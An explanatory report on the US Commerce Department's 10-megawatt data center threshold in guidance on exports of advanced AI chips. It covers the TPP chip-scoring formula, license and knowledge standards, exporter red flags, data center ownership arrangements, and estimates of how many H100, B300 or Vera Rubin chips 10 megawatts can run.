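# The 10-Megawatt Data Center Threshold in US Export Guidance on AI Chips

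## Why export rules look at data centers as well as chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods, including those with military uses. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. On May 13, 2025, it gave exporters guidance with a new kind of test, under which an order deserves extra scrutiny if the chips are going to a data center able to run 10 megawatts or more of them. Megawatts measure electrical power, whereas BIS defines the chips themselves by how fast they compute, so the test uses power as a substitute for computing speed. Whether that works depends on how a data center's power supply relates to the chips it can run, and on which capabilities BIS is trying to restrict and for whom.

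### Chips, servers and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of this arithmetic. The best-known AI chip is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. Newer chips have overtaken it, but it remains a common unit for counting computing power. BIS controls processors of this class, and the servers that contain them, under entries 3A090 and 4A090 of its control list and related entries ending in ".z". "Advanced chip" is shorthand for anything in those entries.

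Training a large model takes many chips. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, describes how they are housed and connected. The smallest working unit is the server, which is roughly a desktop computer without the screen and keyboard. Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100 chips and has a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts. Servers sit in racks, each with a unit that distributes power and a switch that connects the servers to one another and to the internet. A cluster is a group of servers with very fast links between them, which allow thousands of chips to work on a single model. The data center is the cluster plus the building, transformers, cooling, backup generators and guards that keep it running.

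A data center can hold several clusters, or none that are useful for AI. The industry's ordinary business is mostly websites, banking, video and storage. People also use the term "data center" for anything from a single office room with a dozen servers to a campus covering dozens of football pitches. Pilz and Heim suggest always stating a data center's peak power capacity to make clear which kind is meant.

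Power is the rate at which energy is used. A megawatt is a million watts, or a million joules per second. A site that draws 10 megawatts uses 240 megawatt-hours of energy in a day, as much as a site drawing 1 megawatt uses in ten days. Pilz and Heim equate 1 megawatt with about 1,000 US households, so 10 megawatts would supply about 10,000 homes. An electricity bill records energy, which gives some indication of how heavily a site was used over the past month. An exporter deciding whether to ship chips has no such record for them, so the useful figure is the power the site can supply, which limits how much hardware can run there at once.

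### How BIS scores a chip

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). The current form of the score comes from a rule of October 2023, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and the 2 in the formula is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

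Weighting by bit length puts chips with different number formats on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The main threshold in entry 3A090 is 4,800, and a data center chip that scores at or above it is an advanced chip. Slower chips can also qualify if their performance is high enough for their silicon area. BIS added this provision because some chips below its original limits were still useful for training AI with military applications.

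The H100 scores 15,832, more than three times the threshold, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Dividing that score by 8 bits gives about 1,979 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's newer B300 scores about 54,000.

The TPP formula does not include electrical power, so two chips with the same TPP can draw quite different amounts of electricity. Newer chips usually do more computing per watt than older ones. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires companies seeking the more lenient of two review policies for sales to China to report, among other specifications, a chip's TPP and its peak power consumption at that level of performance. Those two figures give the ratio of computing power to electrical power for that chip model, but no single ratio applies to a data center full of unidentified hardware.

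### Destinations, users and uses

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A license is BIS's permission for a transaction, and where the EAR require one, going ahead without it is a violation unless an exception applies. The requirement can apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A transaction that needs a license may still be allowed. BIS announces in advance whether it will review applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial.

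According to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*, the need for a license can depend on the destination country, the end user or the end use. A destination control applies to all items of a given kind sent to a country, whoever receives them. An end-user control depends on the recipient. For example, a server might go to a German bank without a license but need one if the buyer is the German subsidiary of a Chinese company. An end-use control depends on the purpose, such as work on missiles.

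An exporter can read a destination off a shipping document but has to investigate who will use an item and for what, so controls on users and uses commonly depend on what the exporter knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. An exporter who sees a red flag, meaning a sign of a possible violation, has to resolve it before going ahead.

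### From chips in China to computing abroad

BIS first restricted advanced chips by destination. Its controls of October 7, 2022 required a license to send them to China, and soon to Macau as well. BIS cited concerns about weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and argued that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of all three. The concern was with models from the outset, but chips were the part of the process that was physically shipped across borders.

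The October 2023 rule, in effect from November 17 of that year, dealt separately with two gaps in the controls on chip shipments to China. One was diversion, the physical movement of chips to a place or user BIS had not licensed. To address it, BIS extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries through which chips might pass to China, though it said it would presume approval of license applications for most of them.

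The other gap is that a Chinese company could open a data center in a third country, fill it with chips there and train its models from home. BIS wrote that without a further control such companies might get around the rules by "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries". It therefore required a license to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows they are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country of concern. These countries are Macau and the members of the EAR's Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company that meets the headquarters test is a covered company.

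In January 2025 BIS moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a different section of the EAR as part of a worldwide license system, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that system. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), this left exporters unsure whether the older control on covered companies had also lapsed. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the November 2023 requirement had applied throughout and still applied in every country outside the United States. It added that genuine data center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not, for the time being, have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

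By then BIS had loosened one part of the original control on China. Since January 15, 2026, it has reviewed exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, under conditions that include independent testing and a cap on volume. It kept the presumption of denial for covered companies located elsewhere, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. BIS also wanted to know who would use the chips remotely, even when the chips were going to China, so applicants for case-by-case review must list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are.

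Remote access, the use of chips over a network while they stay in someone else's data center, was always the hard case. The 2023 control concerned chips destined for a covered company. It did not clearly settle what happens when a Malaysian company buys the chips, keeps them and rents them out to a Chinese customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity falls outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had seen the problem in 2023 and asked the public what further rules might suit companies that rent out computing power, which it calls infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers. It asked in particular how a provider could tell that a customer was developing a large model with dangerous capabilities.

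In the same rule, BIS invited proposals for chips that could not work together in large numbers, and offered to consider exempting them from the controls. One example was a set of up to 256 chips whose connections to the outside would be too slow for large-scale training. BIS would apparently have accepted even a fast chip if it could never join a big cluster. Its concern was partly about how many chips were used together and how they were connected, which are properties of a site.

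BIS's later measures increasingly dealt with data centers. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a way to approve data centers abroad in advance, so they could receive advanced chips without individual licenses. The 10-megawatt threshold followed in May 2025. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips bound for data centers that provide more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies, and the advance approvals created in 2024 have ended.

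### Four companies in one building

Once the data center is the object of control, it becomes necessary to ask whose data center it is. Pilz and Heim distinguish four arrangements, in which A, B and C stand for separate companies:

| Arrangement | Owns building, power and cooling | Owns the chips | Uses the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with its own data center | A | A | A |
| Tenant in a shared ("colocation") data center | A | B | B |
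| Compute provider in its own data center | A | A | C |
| Compute provider in a shared data center | A | B | C |

A fourth company may be involved if the owner of the building hires someone else to operate it. For example, a property investor might own the site and an operator run the cooling and security, while a compute provider rents floor space for its servers and a software company rents those servers by the hour to train a model. The software company usually does not know where the machines are. BIS divided the roles further when it revised its program for approved data centers in January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the roles as owning the site, guarding it, owning the hardware, securing it against network intrusion, and using the computing power.

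In *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, Robson (2025) advises that export law can affect operators who only host other people's servers. US controls stay with the chips permanently and can reach a foreign operator through its tenants and even its tenants' tenants.

The split also spreads the facts an exporter needs across several parties. The owner or operator of the building knows how much power it can supply. The compute provider knows which chips it has installed and who is paying for them. The exporter's customer may be either of these or a reseller, and the person training the model may deal only with the compute provider. Even an accurate power figure comes from the building's owner or operator, the party furthest from the person training the model.

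### The argument for a power line

Spelled out, the reasoning from a site's megawatts to extra scrutiny of a sale has four premises.

1. A large power supply means many advanced chips. This is a claim about engineering, and it needs the power to be feeding AI hardware and not ordinary servers, cooling or spare capacity. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, and thought that only a small fraction of them held large AI clusters. They still considered megawatts one of the best available stand-ins for computing capacity, since operators hardly ever publish the performance of their hardware.

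2. Many chips can train capable models. The chips must have fast enough links between them, and someone must be able to keep them on one job for long enough. What counts as capable also changes from year to year, while the number 10 stays where it is.

3. Sites abroad can serve covered companies. Here the evidence is commercial and legal: who rents computing power from whom, and under which rules.

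4. Exporters can learn a site's power and check it. A threshold that rests on an unverifiable answer from the buyer would mostly catch honest buyers.

If all four premises are true, a site of 10 megawatts or more could train a capable model for a covered company, but this is far from proof that it will. Sites that serve banks, universities and American software companies fit the same description. A site's fitting it is a good reason to ask the buyer more questions, but not enough by itself to justify refusing the sale. It also doesn't follow that a 6-megawatt site is safe. That would be true only if sites below the threshold could not do comparable work, either alone or together with other sites.

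## What the 10-megawatt guidance asks of exporters

The 10-megawatt threshold appears in the last of seven "due diligence actions" (checks a seller should make on a buyer) in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The five-page document also contains eleven red flags, a page on existing controls that may apply to AI training, and a checklist of information to collect from customers. BIS published it together with a warning about Chinese AI chips and a policy statement on chips used to train AI models.

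### Extra scrutiny and license requirements

BIS asks exporters to find out whether a data center has "the infrastructure to operate servers containing advanced ICs greater than 10 megawatts" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). Such data centers "merit additional scrutiny". BIS recommends the seven actions for new customers and for compute providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which largely matches the membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about forty countries. The group includes Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, but not Malaysia, Singapore or the Gulf states. The recommendation doesn't cover a long-standing customer that runs chips only for its own business, even if its site draws 100 megawatts.

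BIS is concerned that a large site may be able to provide many advanced chips for training AI models for parties headquartered in countries of concern, where the training may support weapons of mass destruction (WMD) or military intelligence. That last condition narrows the concern considerably, since a Chinese retailer that rents chips in Malaysia to train a shopping assistant does not obviously meet it. The stated concern also mentions only training, so it does not obviously cover a company that only runs finished models there. BIS dropped the training-only limit in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which refers to both training and running models.

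A site's size does not by itself create a license requirement. The requirements that BIS points to in the guidance are in part 744 of the EAR, which restricts exports based on their users and uses. Lawyers call these restrictions catch-all controls because they can apply even to goods on no control list. BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy End User and End Use Based* covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) explains that a separate section, 744.22, prohibits unlicensed exports of any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item is intended, even in part, for military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries.

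BIS lists three activities that may need a license under these controls. The first is exporting advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign compute provider, who will use them to train models for parties headquartered in countries of concern. The second is transferring chips within a foreign country, which includes changing the use or user of chips already installed. The third is any support or service by a US person that may assist such training. The condition for all three is knowledge that the model will be used for WMD or military intelligence.

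The catch-all controls would apply only if an exporter knew whom the training was for and what the finished model would do. One part of the document calls for scrutiny of a large site if training there *may* support a prohibited use, and the other requires a license if the exporter knows that the model *will* be put to one. Lawyers have described the trigger in different ways. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* treats supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies as a red flag that prohibited uses are possible, so the exporter would have to investigate before it knew anything about weapons.

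### How a recommendation acquires legal force

Exporters rarely have proof of what a compute provider's customer will do with a model, but under the EAR, awareness that a use is highly probable counts as knowledge of it. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning the facts.

Carlson and Huneke describe how this standard works in practice in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*. The EAR have contained it since 1996, and US law on foreign bribery has used the same definition since 1988. In one bribery case, the evidence of high probability was circumstantial. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that privatizations there were especially prone to it, had seen press reports about a business partner's past conduct, and had placed shell companies between the two of them. Carlson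 and Huneke, writing more than a year before the 10-megawatt guidance, expected BIS to use its published red flags similarly, as evidence of what an exporter must have realized.

A comparable case against a chip seller might rest on a 12-megawatt site, a compute provider founded last year, an unanswered question about its users, and BIS's published explanation of why those facts matter. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) states that the new documents "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters, even though they are not regulations. This seems right in a limited sense, because after May 2025 a seller can hardly claim not to have understood why a large site might be a concern. But the guidance contains no facts about any particular customer, and size alone is weak evidence that a weapons program will use the chips.

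*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's general advice on customers, sets out how a seller should handle possible red flags. If there are none, the seller may usually rely on what the customer says and has no duty to check it. If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire and then reconsider the whole transaction. If there is a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the sale or put the matter to BIS, for example by applying for a license.

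The same advice forbids self-blinding, which means cutting off information that would normally reach the company. BIS gives the example of a company telling its salespeople to discourage customers from discussing the actual end use. By the same logic, a seller whose engineers routinely ask about a site's power supply should not tell them to stop asking or to keep the answer from the compliance department. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor in enforcement.

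A capacity above 10 megawatts is not one of the eleven red flags, so under the general advice a large site does not by itself trigger the duty to inquire. But the first two red flags are so broad that a seller will usually have some duty to inquire whatever the site's size. One applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022. The other applies to customers that received some before then and have received significantly more since. Few AI data centers can avoid both, because the customer would need to have bought advanced chips before October 2022 and not many more since. The 10-megawatt line therefore mainly affects how far the inquiry should go.

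Skipping the recommended checks is not in itself a violation, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, but BIS could treat it as willful avoidance of facts, and therefore as knowledge. It could also increase the penalty for a violation. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warns that BIS might count a failure to update company policies as an aggravating factor. WilmerHale cites a senior BIS official who said the agency planned larger penalties where red flags were present or exporters had not done enough checking.

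BIS also warned that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List if they train models for parties headquartered in countries of concern and those models could support WMD or military intelligence, even if the foreign parties have violated nothing. Exports to listed parties need a license, which BIS often refuses, so a listed compute provider could lose its supply of US chips. Arnold & Porter notes that the warning covers companies that lack the knowledge required for a violation, and companies whose activities have no other connection to the EAR. Crowell & Moring compares it to a secondary sanction, which penalizes foreigners for dealings that US law does not directly govern. The risk of being listed gives compute providers their own reason to know who is renting their chips and to answer when a supplier asks.

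### Too little power and too much

BIS uses electrical power in two opposite ways in the guidance. Red flag 10 applies when a data center does not or cannot affirm that it has the infrastructure, such as power, cooling capacity and floor space, to run the chips it has ordered. If a site with 2 megawatts to spare orders servers that need 5, some of the servers may be going elsewhere. This kind of test is old, and the general advice has similar examples, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, or a buyer who wants 120-volt equipment for a country that runs on 220 volts.

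The seventh due diligence action covers the opposite case, a site with plenty of power. Diversion is less of a worry there because the site can plausibly use everything it orders, but the extra power also counts against the buyer because the chips could be serving a user in a country of concern.

A buyer who plans to divert servers could try to avoid scrutiny by claiming a site that is large enough to run them but under 10 megawatts. If the order needs 7 megawatts, including cooling, the buyer would do best to claim a site of 8 or 9 megawatts. This doesn't work for an order that needs more than 10 megawatts, because any site able to run it is also large enough to merit scrutiny. For smaller orders, the seller has to check whether the claimed site exists and has the power.

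BIS recommends asking the data center for a written attestation that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the type of server in the order. It also calls it good practice for suppliers to visit the site or have independent certified auditors confirm the attestation. The attestation is of limited help in applying the 10-megawatt threshold because it covers the type of server the site can run, not the number. The checklist at the end of the guidance covers everything from business licenses to installation addresses except power capacity, so a seller could collect every item on it and still not know whether the site is above or below the threshold.

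The assurances about users also leave gaps. Red flag 11 applies when a compute provider does not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. It does not mention users' parent companies, so a provider could truthfully give that assurance about a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary. The checklist contains a different assurance, that the provider is not giving access to advanced chips for training models on behalf of parties headquartered in any country of concern. This covers more countries, but only model training. A careful seller would ask for both assurances and ask who owns the users.

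### Ten megawatts of what?

BIS did not define how to measure the 10 megawatts. For example, a data center with a 12-megawatt grid connection might use 3 megawatts for cooling and other overhead, leaving 9 for servers and network equipment. If ordinary web and storage servers use 2 of those 9, then 7 are currently available for advanced chips. The site is over the threshold if measured by facility power, but under it if measured by IT load or by the power available for advanced chips.

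The wording fits IT load best, because the 10 megawatts seem to describe the servers that the site could operate rather than the whole building. Those include any AI servers that could replace old web servers, so on this reading the relevant figure for the example is 9 megawatts, provided that the cooling can cope. But the phrase is ungrammatical and can be read in other ways, and lawyers have not treated it as a technical definition. When National Law Review mentioned the guidance eighteen months later, it referred simply to data centers above 10 megawatts, which sounds like the size of the whole site. A cautious seller would probably use facility power, because it is the largest of the three figures and so covers every site that the other two would.

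The guidance is inconsistent about a site of exactly 10 megawatts. Exporters are to look for capacity "greater than" 10 megawatts, but the next sentence applies the scrutiny to sites "at or above" that figure. The difference has little practical effect, because reaching 10 megawatts does not trigger a license requirement and a seller who includes such a site only has to ask a few more questions.

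The threshold is harder to apply to sites built in phases. A campus might have 6 megawatts in service and another 14 under construction. BIS asks whether data centers "have" the infrastructure, which suggests counting only the 6. But it asks because of what the site may be able to provide, and the definition of knowledge covers events that are highly likely to happen later. Servers shipped today may still be running when the second phase opens. If the seller knows about the expansion, it would be sensible to count it.

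In every version, the threshold applies to the size of the site, not the order. Ten servers bound for a 50-megawatt campus are above it, while several hundred bound for a 9-megawatt site are below it.

BIS did not explain why it chose 10 megawatts over 5 or 50. It did not say how many chips the figure was meant to represent or name an AI model that such a site could train. Pilz and Heim had already used 10 megawatts as the cutoff for large data centers in their 2023 survey, but nothing in the guidance indicates that BIS took the number from them.

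### A worked example

Suppose the 12-megawatt site belongs to a compute provider founded in 2024 in a country outside Group A:1. In 2025, exporting advanced chips to that country did not require a license based on destination. The provider orders 500 servers with eight H100 chips each, or 4,000 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts per server, the order needs 5.1 megawatts before cooling, within the 7 megawatts available.

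The provider raises the first red flag because it is a new customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022. The seller must therefore make inquiries. The site is also above the 10-megawatt threshold if the seller measures it by facility power. The table lists the main questions and what would follow from each answer under the 2025 rules and guidance.

| Question | Answer | What follows |
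|---|---|---|
| Can the site run the servers? | Yes, with power contracts and a site visit to confirm it | The order fits the site. Questions about users remain. |
| | No, other tenants have reserved most of the 7 megawatts | Red flag 10. The seller holds the order until the provider explains where the servers will run. |
| Who owns the provider? | Its ultimate parent is in China | The sale needs a license because the provider is a covered company, whatever the site's size. |
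| | The provider refuses to say | Red flag 5, which covers unknown headquarters and parent companies. The seller resolves it, drops the sale or goes to BIS. |
| Who will use the chips? | Local banks and a university, under contracts the seller has seen | The sale can go ahead if nothing else is suspicious. The seller keeps the records. |
| | The provider's customer list is confidential | Red flag 11, unless the provider can at least affirm that no user is headquartered in China. |
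| | A Chinese company, to train a model for a military intelligence agency | The sale needs a license under the catch-all controls. |
| | A Chinese company, to train a translation model for consumers | Unclear. |

The last case shows how little guidance a seller had on an ordinary commercial customer. The catch-all controls would apply only if the seller knew of a link to WMD or military intelligence. It was still unsettled whether the 2023 control on covered companies applied to one that only rented the chips. BIS has since given an answer that also covers past sales. WilmerHale reports that BIS now reads the 2023 control as applying when a covered company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power, and that BIS says companies in violation should disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's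 claims about the legal status of past deployments "contestable". BIS could still decide that a sale had needed a license even if the seller had followed every step of the 2025 guidance.

The November 2026 rule sets the limit for new sales in computing power. National Law Review calculates that 95 eight-chip H100 servers exceed it, so less than a fifth of the translation company's order would be enough to require a license.

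### Burden, vagueness and the case for flexibility

Trade lawyers generally took the guidance to mean more work for sellers. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* observed that BIS planned to drop license requirements for many countries while expecting substantially more from companies' own compliance checks. Arnold & Porter described the approach as voluntary due diligence under threat of enforcement, and advised companies to follow the spirit of the controls as well as the letter. This shifts much of the work of screening from BIS's licensing staff to sellers. A seller whose customer is on another continent may have to pay for a site visit or an auditor, and it cannot compel an answer as a government could.

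It is also hard to know when a seller has done enough. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) refers to "inherently subjective judgments" about how much to investigate. These judgments are especially hard above 10 megawatts, because BIS did not say what additional scrutiny a large site should get. It already recommends the other six actions, which include checking owners, end users and intended uses, for new customers at sites of any size. A seller could reasonably guess that visits and audits, which are good practice for everyone, become close to obligatory above 10 megawatts.

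More exact rules have also drawn criticism. In April 2025, a month before the guidance, SIA (2025), the trade association of the US semiconductor industry, criticized the AI Diffusion Rule, which specified exactly how much computing power could go where, as complex and impractical. Guidance is quicker to issue and change, which is useful when each generation of chips does more computing per megawatt. It also lets a seller treat a university's 15-megawatt site differently from one belonging to a company with no website and an unknown owner. A fixed license threshold would put both through the same process.

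Another advantage of this flexibility is that staying just below 10 megawatts offers little protection. If exceeding 10 megawatts triggered a license requirement, developers would have an obvious reason to build 9.5-megawatt sites. Under the knowledge standard, a 9.5-megawatt site with evasive owners and Chinese users can be as much of a problem as a larger one. Carlson and Huneke warn companies against relying on technicalities because "high probability" has no exact threshold and officials can ask what the seller believed was happening.

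The weakness of this argument is that compliance departments prefer numerical thresholds, and 10 megawatts is the only measure of a data center's size in the guidance. A seller could easily turn it into a checkbox on a form, then visit the sites of buyers who tick it and quickly approve everyone else. That seller would be misreading the guidance, but BIS has provided no other way to decide which sites need the expensive checks.

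## How many advanced chips 10 megawatts can run

Ten megawatts can run about 6,000 to 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 13,000 of an older model, or about 3,000 of the newest. The 3,000 newest chips would do by far the most computing. These figures assume that the power goes to AI hardware and its cooling, and they depend on which of a site's several power figures the 10 megawatts refers to.

### Several power figures for one site

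Facility power includes the IT load, which is the power used by the computing equipment, plus the power used for cooling and lighting and the power lost in converting electricity between voltages. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT load. A site that draws 13 megawatts to run 10 megawatts of equipment has a PUE of 1.3. A lower PUE means less overhead, and a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.

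In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) define nameplate capacity as the IT load a facility was designed to serve. Contracted capacity, which they call grid interconnection capacity, is the most power the site has asked its utility to supply, including a safety margin. They estimate that data centers use only about half of this capacity because they keep reserves for failures and maintenance, but say the evidence is limited. Actual draw is the metered power use, which varies with the workload.

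Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* for H100 clusters show how large the reserves can be. An H100 server has six power supplies and shuts down if fewer than four have power. One server shutting down can stop a training job across the whole cluster. Nvidia therefore asks for three power feeds to each rack, each able to carry half the peak load. Together the feeds can carry 150% of what the servers need, so 10 megawatts of rack feeds would support only 6.7 megawatts of servers. Poorly matched circuits waste more capacity. With one common type, a rack of four servers needs 20.4 kilowatts from a circuit that can supply 32.8, and nothing else can use the difference.

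Estimates of PUE also vary. Pilz and Heim's industry survey found that supporting infrastructure takes 10% to 40% of a site's power, or a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.7. Smith and colleagues estimate that US facilities serving AI equipment averaged 1.145 in 2024, compared with 1.45 for all US data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses 1.4 for AI data centers.

The two AI figures differ partly because Smith and colleagues average over a year, while Epoch AI assumes a site at full load. The peak figure matters more for counting chips, since the site has to cool all of them on the hottest day of the year. Cooling needs also depend on climate. Nvidia notes that a liquid-cooled site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest weeks, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year. A site in Malaysia would presumably be closer to the one in Arizona. A ratio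 of 1.3 is a reasonable middle value.

### The calculation for the H100

The number of chips a site can run is:

chips = facility power ÷ overhead ratio ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server

An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, but the power per chip must also cover the server's processors, memory, fans and network cards. Nvidia (2024) gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its eight-chip server, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Ten megawatts of IT load can therefore run about 7,800 chips (10,000 ÷ 1.275). If the 10 megawatts is facility power and the overhead ratio is 1.3, only 7.7 megawatts reaches the servers, enough for about 6,000 chips.

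The table shows how the answer changes with the meaning of "10 megawatts". It uses an overhead ratio of 1.3 unless it gives another.

| What the 10 megawatts measures | H100 chips |
|---|---|
| IT load, all of it for AI servers | 7,800 |
| IT load, with 14% extra for separate network and management equipment | 6,900 |
| Facility power, overhead ratio 1.145 | 6,800 |
| Facility power, overhead ratio 1.3 | 6,000 |
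| Facility power, overhead ratio 1.45 | 5,400 |
| Contracted capacity, half of it in use | 3,000 |
| Average metered IT load, servers training models | at least 9,300 |
| Average metered IT load, servers running finished models | at least 21,800 |

The figure for contracted capacity is probably too low. Part of the unused half is power the site could supply but the servers don't draw, because they seldom run at full power.

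For the same reason, the last two figures are much higher than the others. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power and that training keeps a server busy 80% of the time, so a training server averages at most 84% of its rated power. Servers that answer users' requests are busy much less, because operators install enough of them for the busiest hours. Smith and colleagues expect these servers to be busy about 20% of the time by 2030, which gives an average of at most 36% of rated power. A site that averages 10 megawatts while answering requests would need about 28 megawatts to run all its servers at full power, so a meter reading can badly understate how much computing the site could do if its owner switched it to training.

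Most of the other figures are between 5,000 and 8,000, but some authors use 10,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s and cites Nvidia's datasheet. According to the datasheet, that many chips would need up to 12.75 megawatts before cooling, or 16.6 with an overhead ratio of 1.3. One kilowatt per chip is accurate enough for the study's comparison of facilities that differ in size by factors of ten, from 100 chips to 100,000, but not for judging which side of BIS's threshold a site is on.

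Pilz and Heim's estimate is closer, at 15,686 H100s for a 20-megawatt data center. They use the same calculation as the first row of the table and call it simplified because it leaves no power for cooling.

The formula also agrees fairly well with estimates based on chip power. Epoch AI estimates a facility's total power by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 2.5. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one needs 1.75 kilowatts of facility power, and a 10-megawatt facility can run about 5,700 of them.

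### Older and newer chips

Before the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip was the A100. Pilz and Heim cite Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with around 13,000 A100s and a power capacity of about 10 megawatts, or less than 0.8 kilowatts per chip, probably including cooling. The standard A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just above BIS's control threshold of 4,800.

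The GB200 generation put 72 chips in a liquid-cooled rack. In Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a standard design for large clusters, eight racks with 576 chips need 1.2 megawatts, including networking, storage and management servers. At that rate, 10 megawatts can run 4,800 chips. Epoch AI calculates that equipment outside the servers adds 14% to the power in this design, which implies about 132 kilowatts for a rack alone. Ten megawatts could therefore run about 5,500 chips if it powered only the racks. TechRadar (2024) gave a figure of 120 kilowatts per rack when Nvidia unveiled the design.

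In Nvidia's version of the same design for the later B300, a rack holds four eight-chip servers and draws about 56 kilowatts, or 1.75 kilowatts per chip.

Vera Rubin, which Nvidia now says is in full production, also puts 72 chips in a rack. The rack is rated at 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting. According to Hashrate Index, a trade publication, the rack performs 2.5 quintillion operations a second in training and 3.6 quintillion when running finished models, both on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying these rates by the bit length gives the rack a TPP of 10 million or 14.4 million. The table below uses the lower figure and takes the scores for the H100, GB200 and B300 from National Law Review.

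| Hardware | Kilowatts per chip | Chips per 10 MW of IT load | Aggregate TPP per 10 MW | Compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, as installed in Leonardo | 0.77 | 13,000 | 65 million | 0.5 |
| H100 | 1.28 | 7,800 | 124 million | 1 |
| GB200 | 1.83 | 5,500 | 197 million | 1.6 |
| B300 | 1.75 | 5,700 | 309 million | 2.5 |
| Vera Rubin | 3.15 | 3,200 | 440 million | 3.5 |

For facility power with an overhead ratio of 1.3, divide the chips and the TPP by 1.3, except perhaps for Leonardo.

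Replacing H100s with Vera Rubin racks would cut the number of chips in a 10-megawatt site by about 60% but multiply its aggregate TPP by 3.5. The number of chips is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a site can do, though BIS's stated worry about large sites is that they may provide access to "a large quantity" of advanced chips.

Some of the growth comes from BIS's practice of counting only a chip's best score across bit lengths. The B300's score is 1.5 times the GB200's, which matches the improvement Nvidia advertises for 4-bit arithmetic alone. A developer who trains using numbers with more bits may gain much less from the newer chip than its TPP suggests. The higher Vera Rubin figure, which applies to running models rather than training them, would raise the last row to about 630 million.

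Even for a known chip, the number that 10 megawatts can run depends on the operator's choices. At a lower power setting, a Vera Rubin rack draws about 190 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts could run 3,800 chips at reduced speed. Nvidia also offers a system that moves unused power between racks. The company advertises up to 40% more chips from the same site power, but only at sites designed for relatively warm cooling water, and the gain is smaller for training than for running models. Nvidia warns that a chip's rated power does not predict how much it will draw in use.

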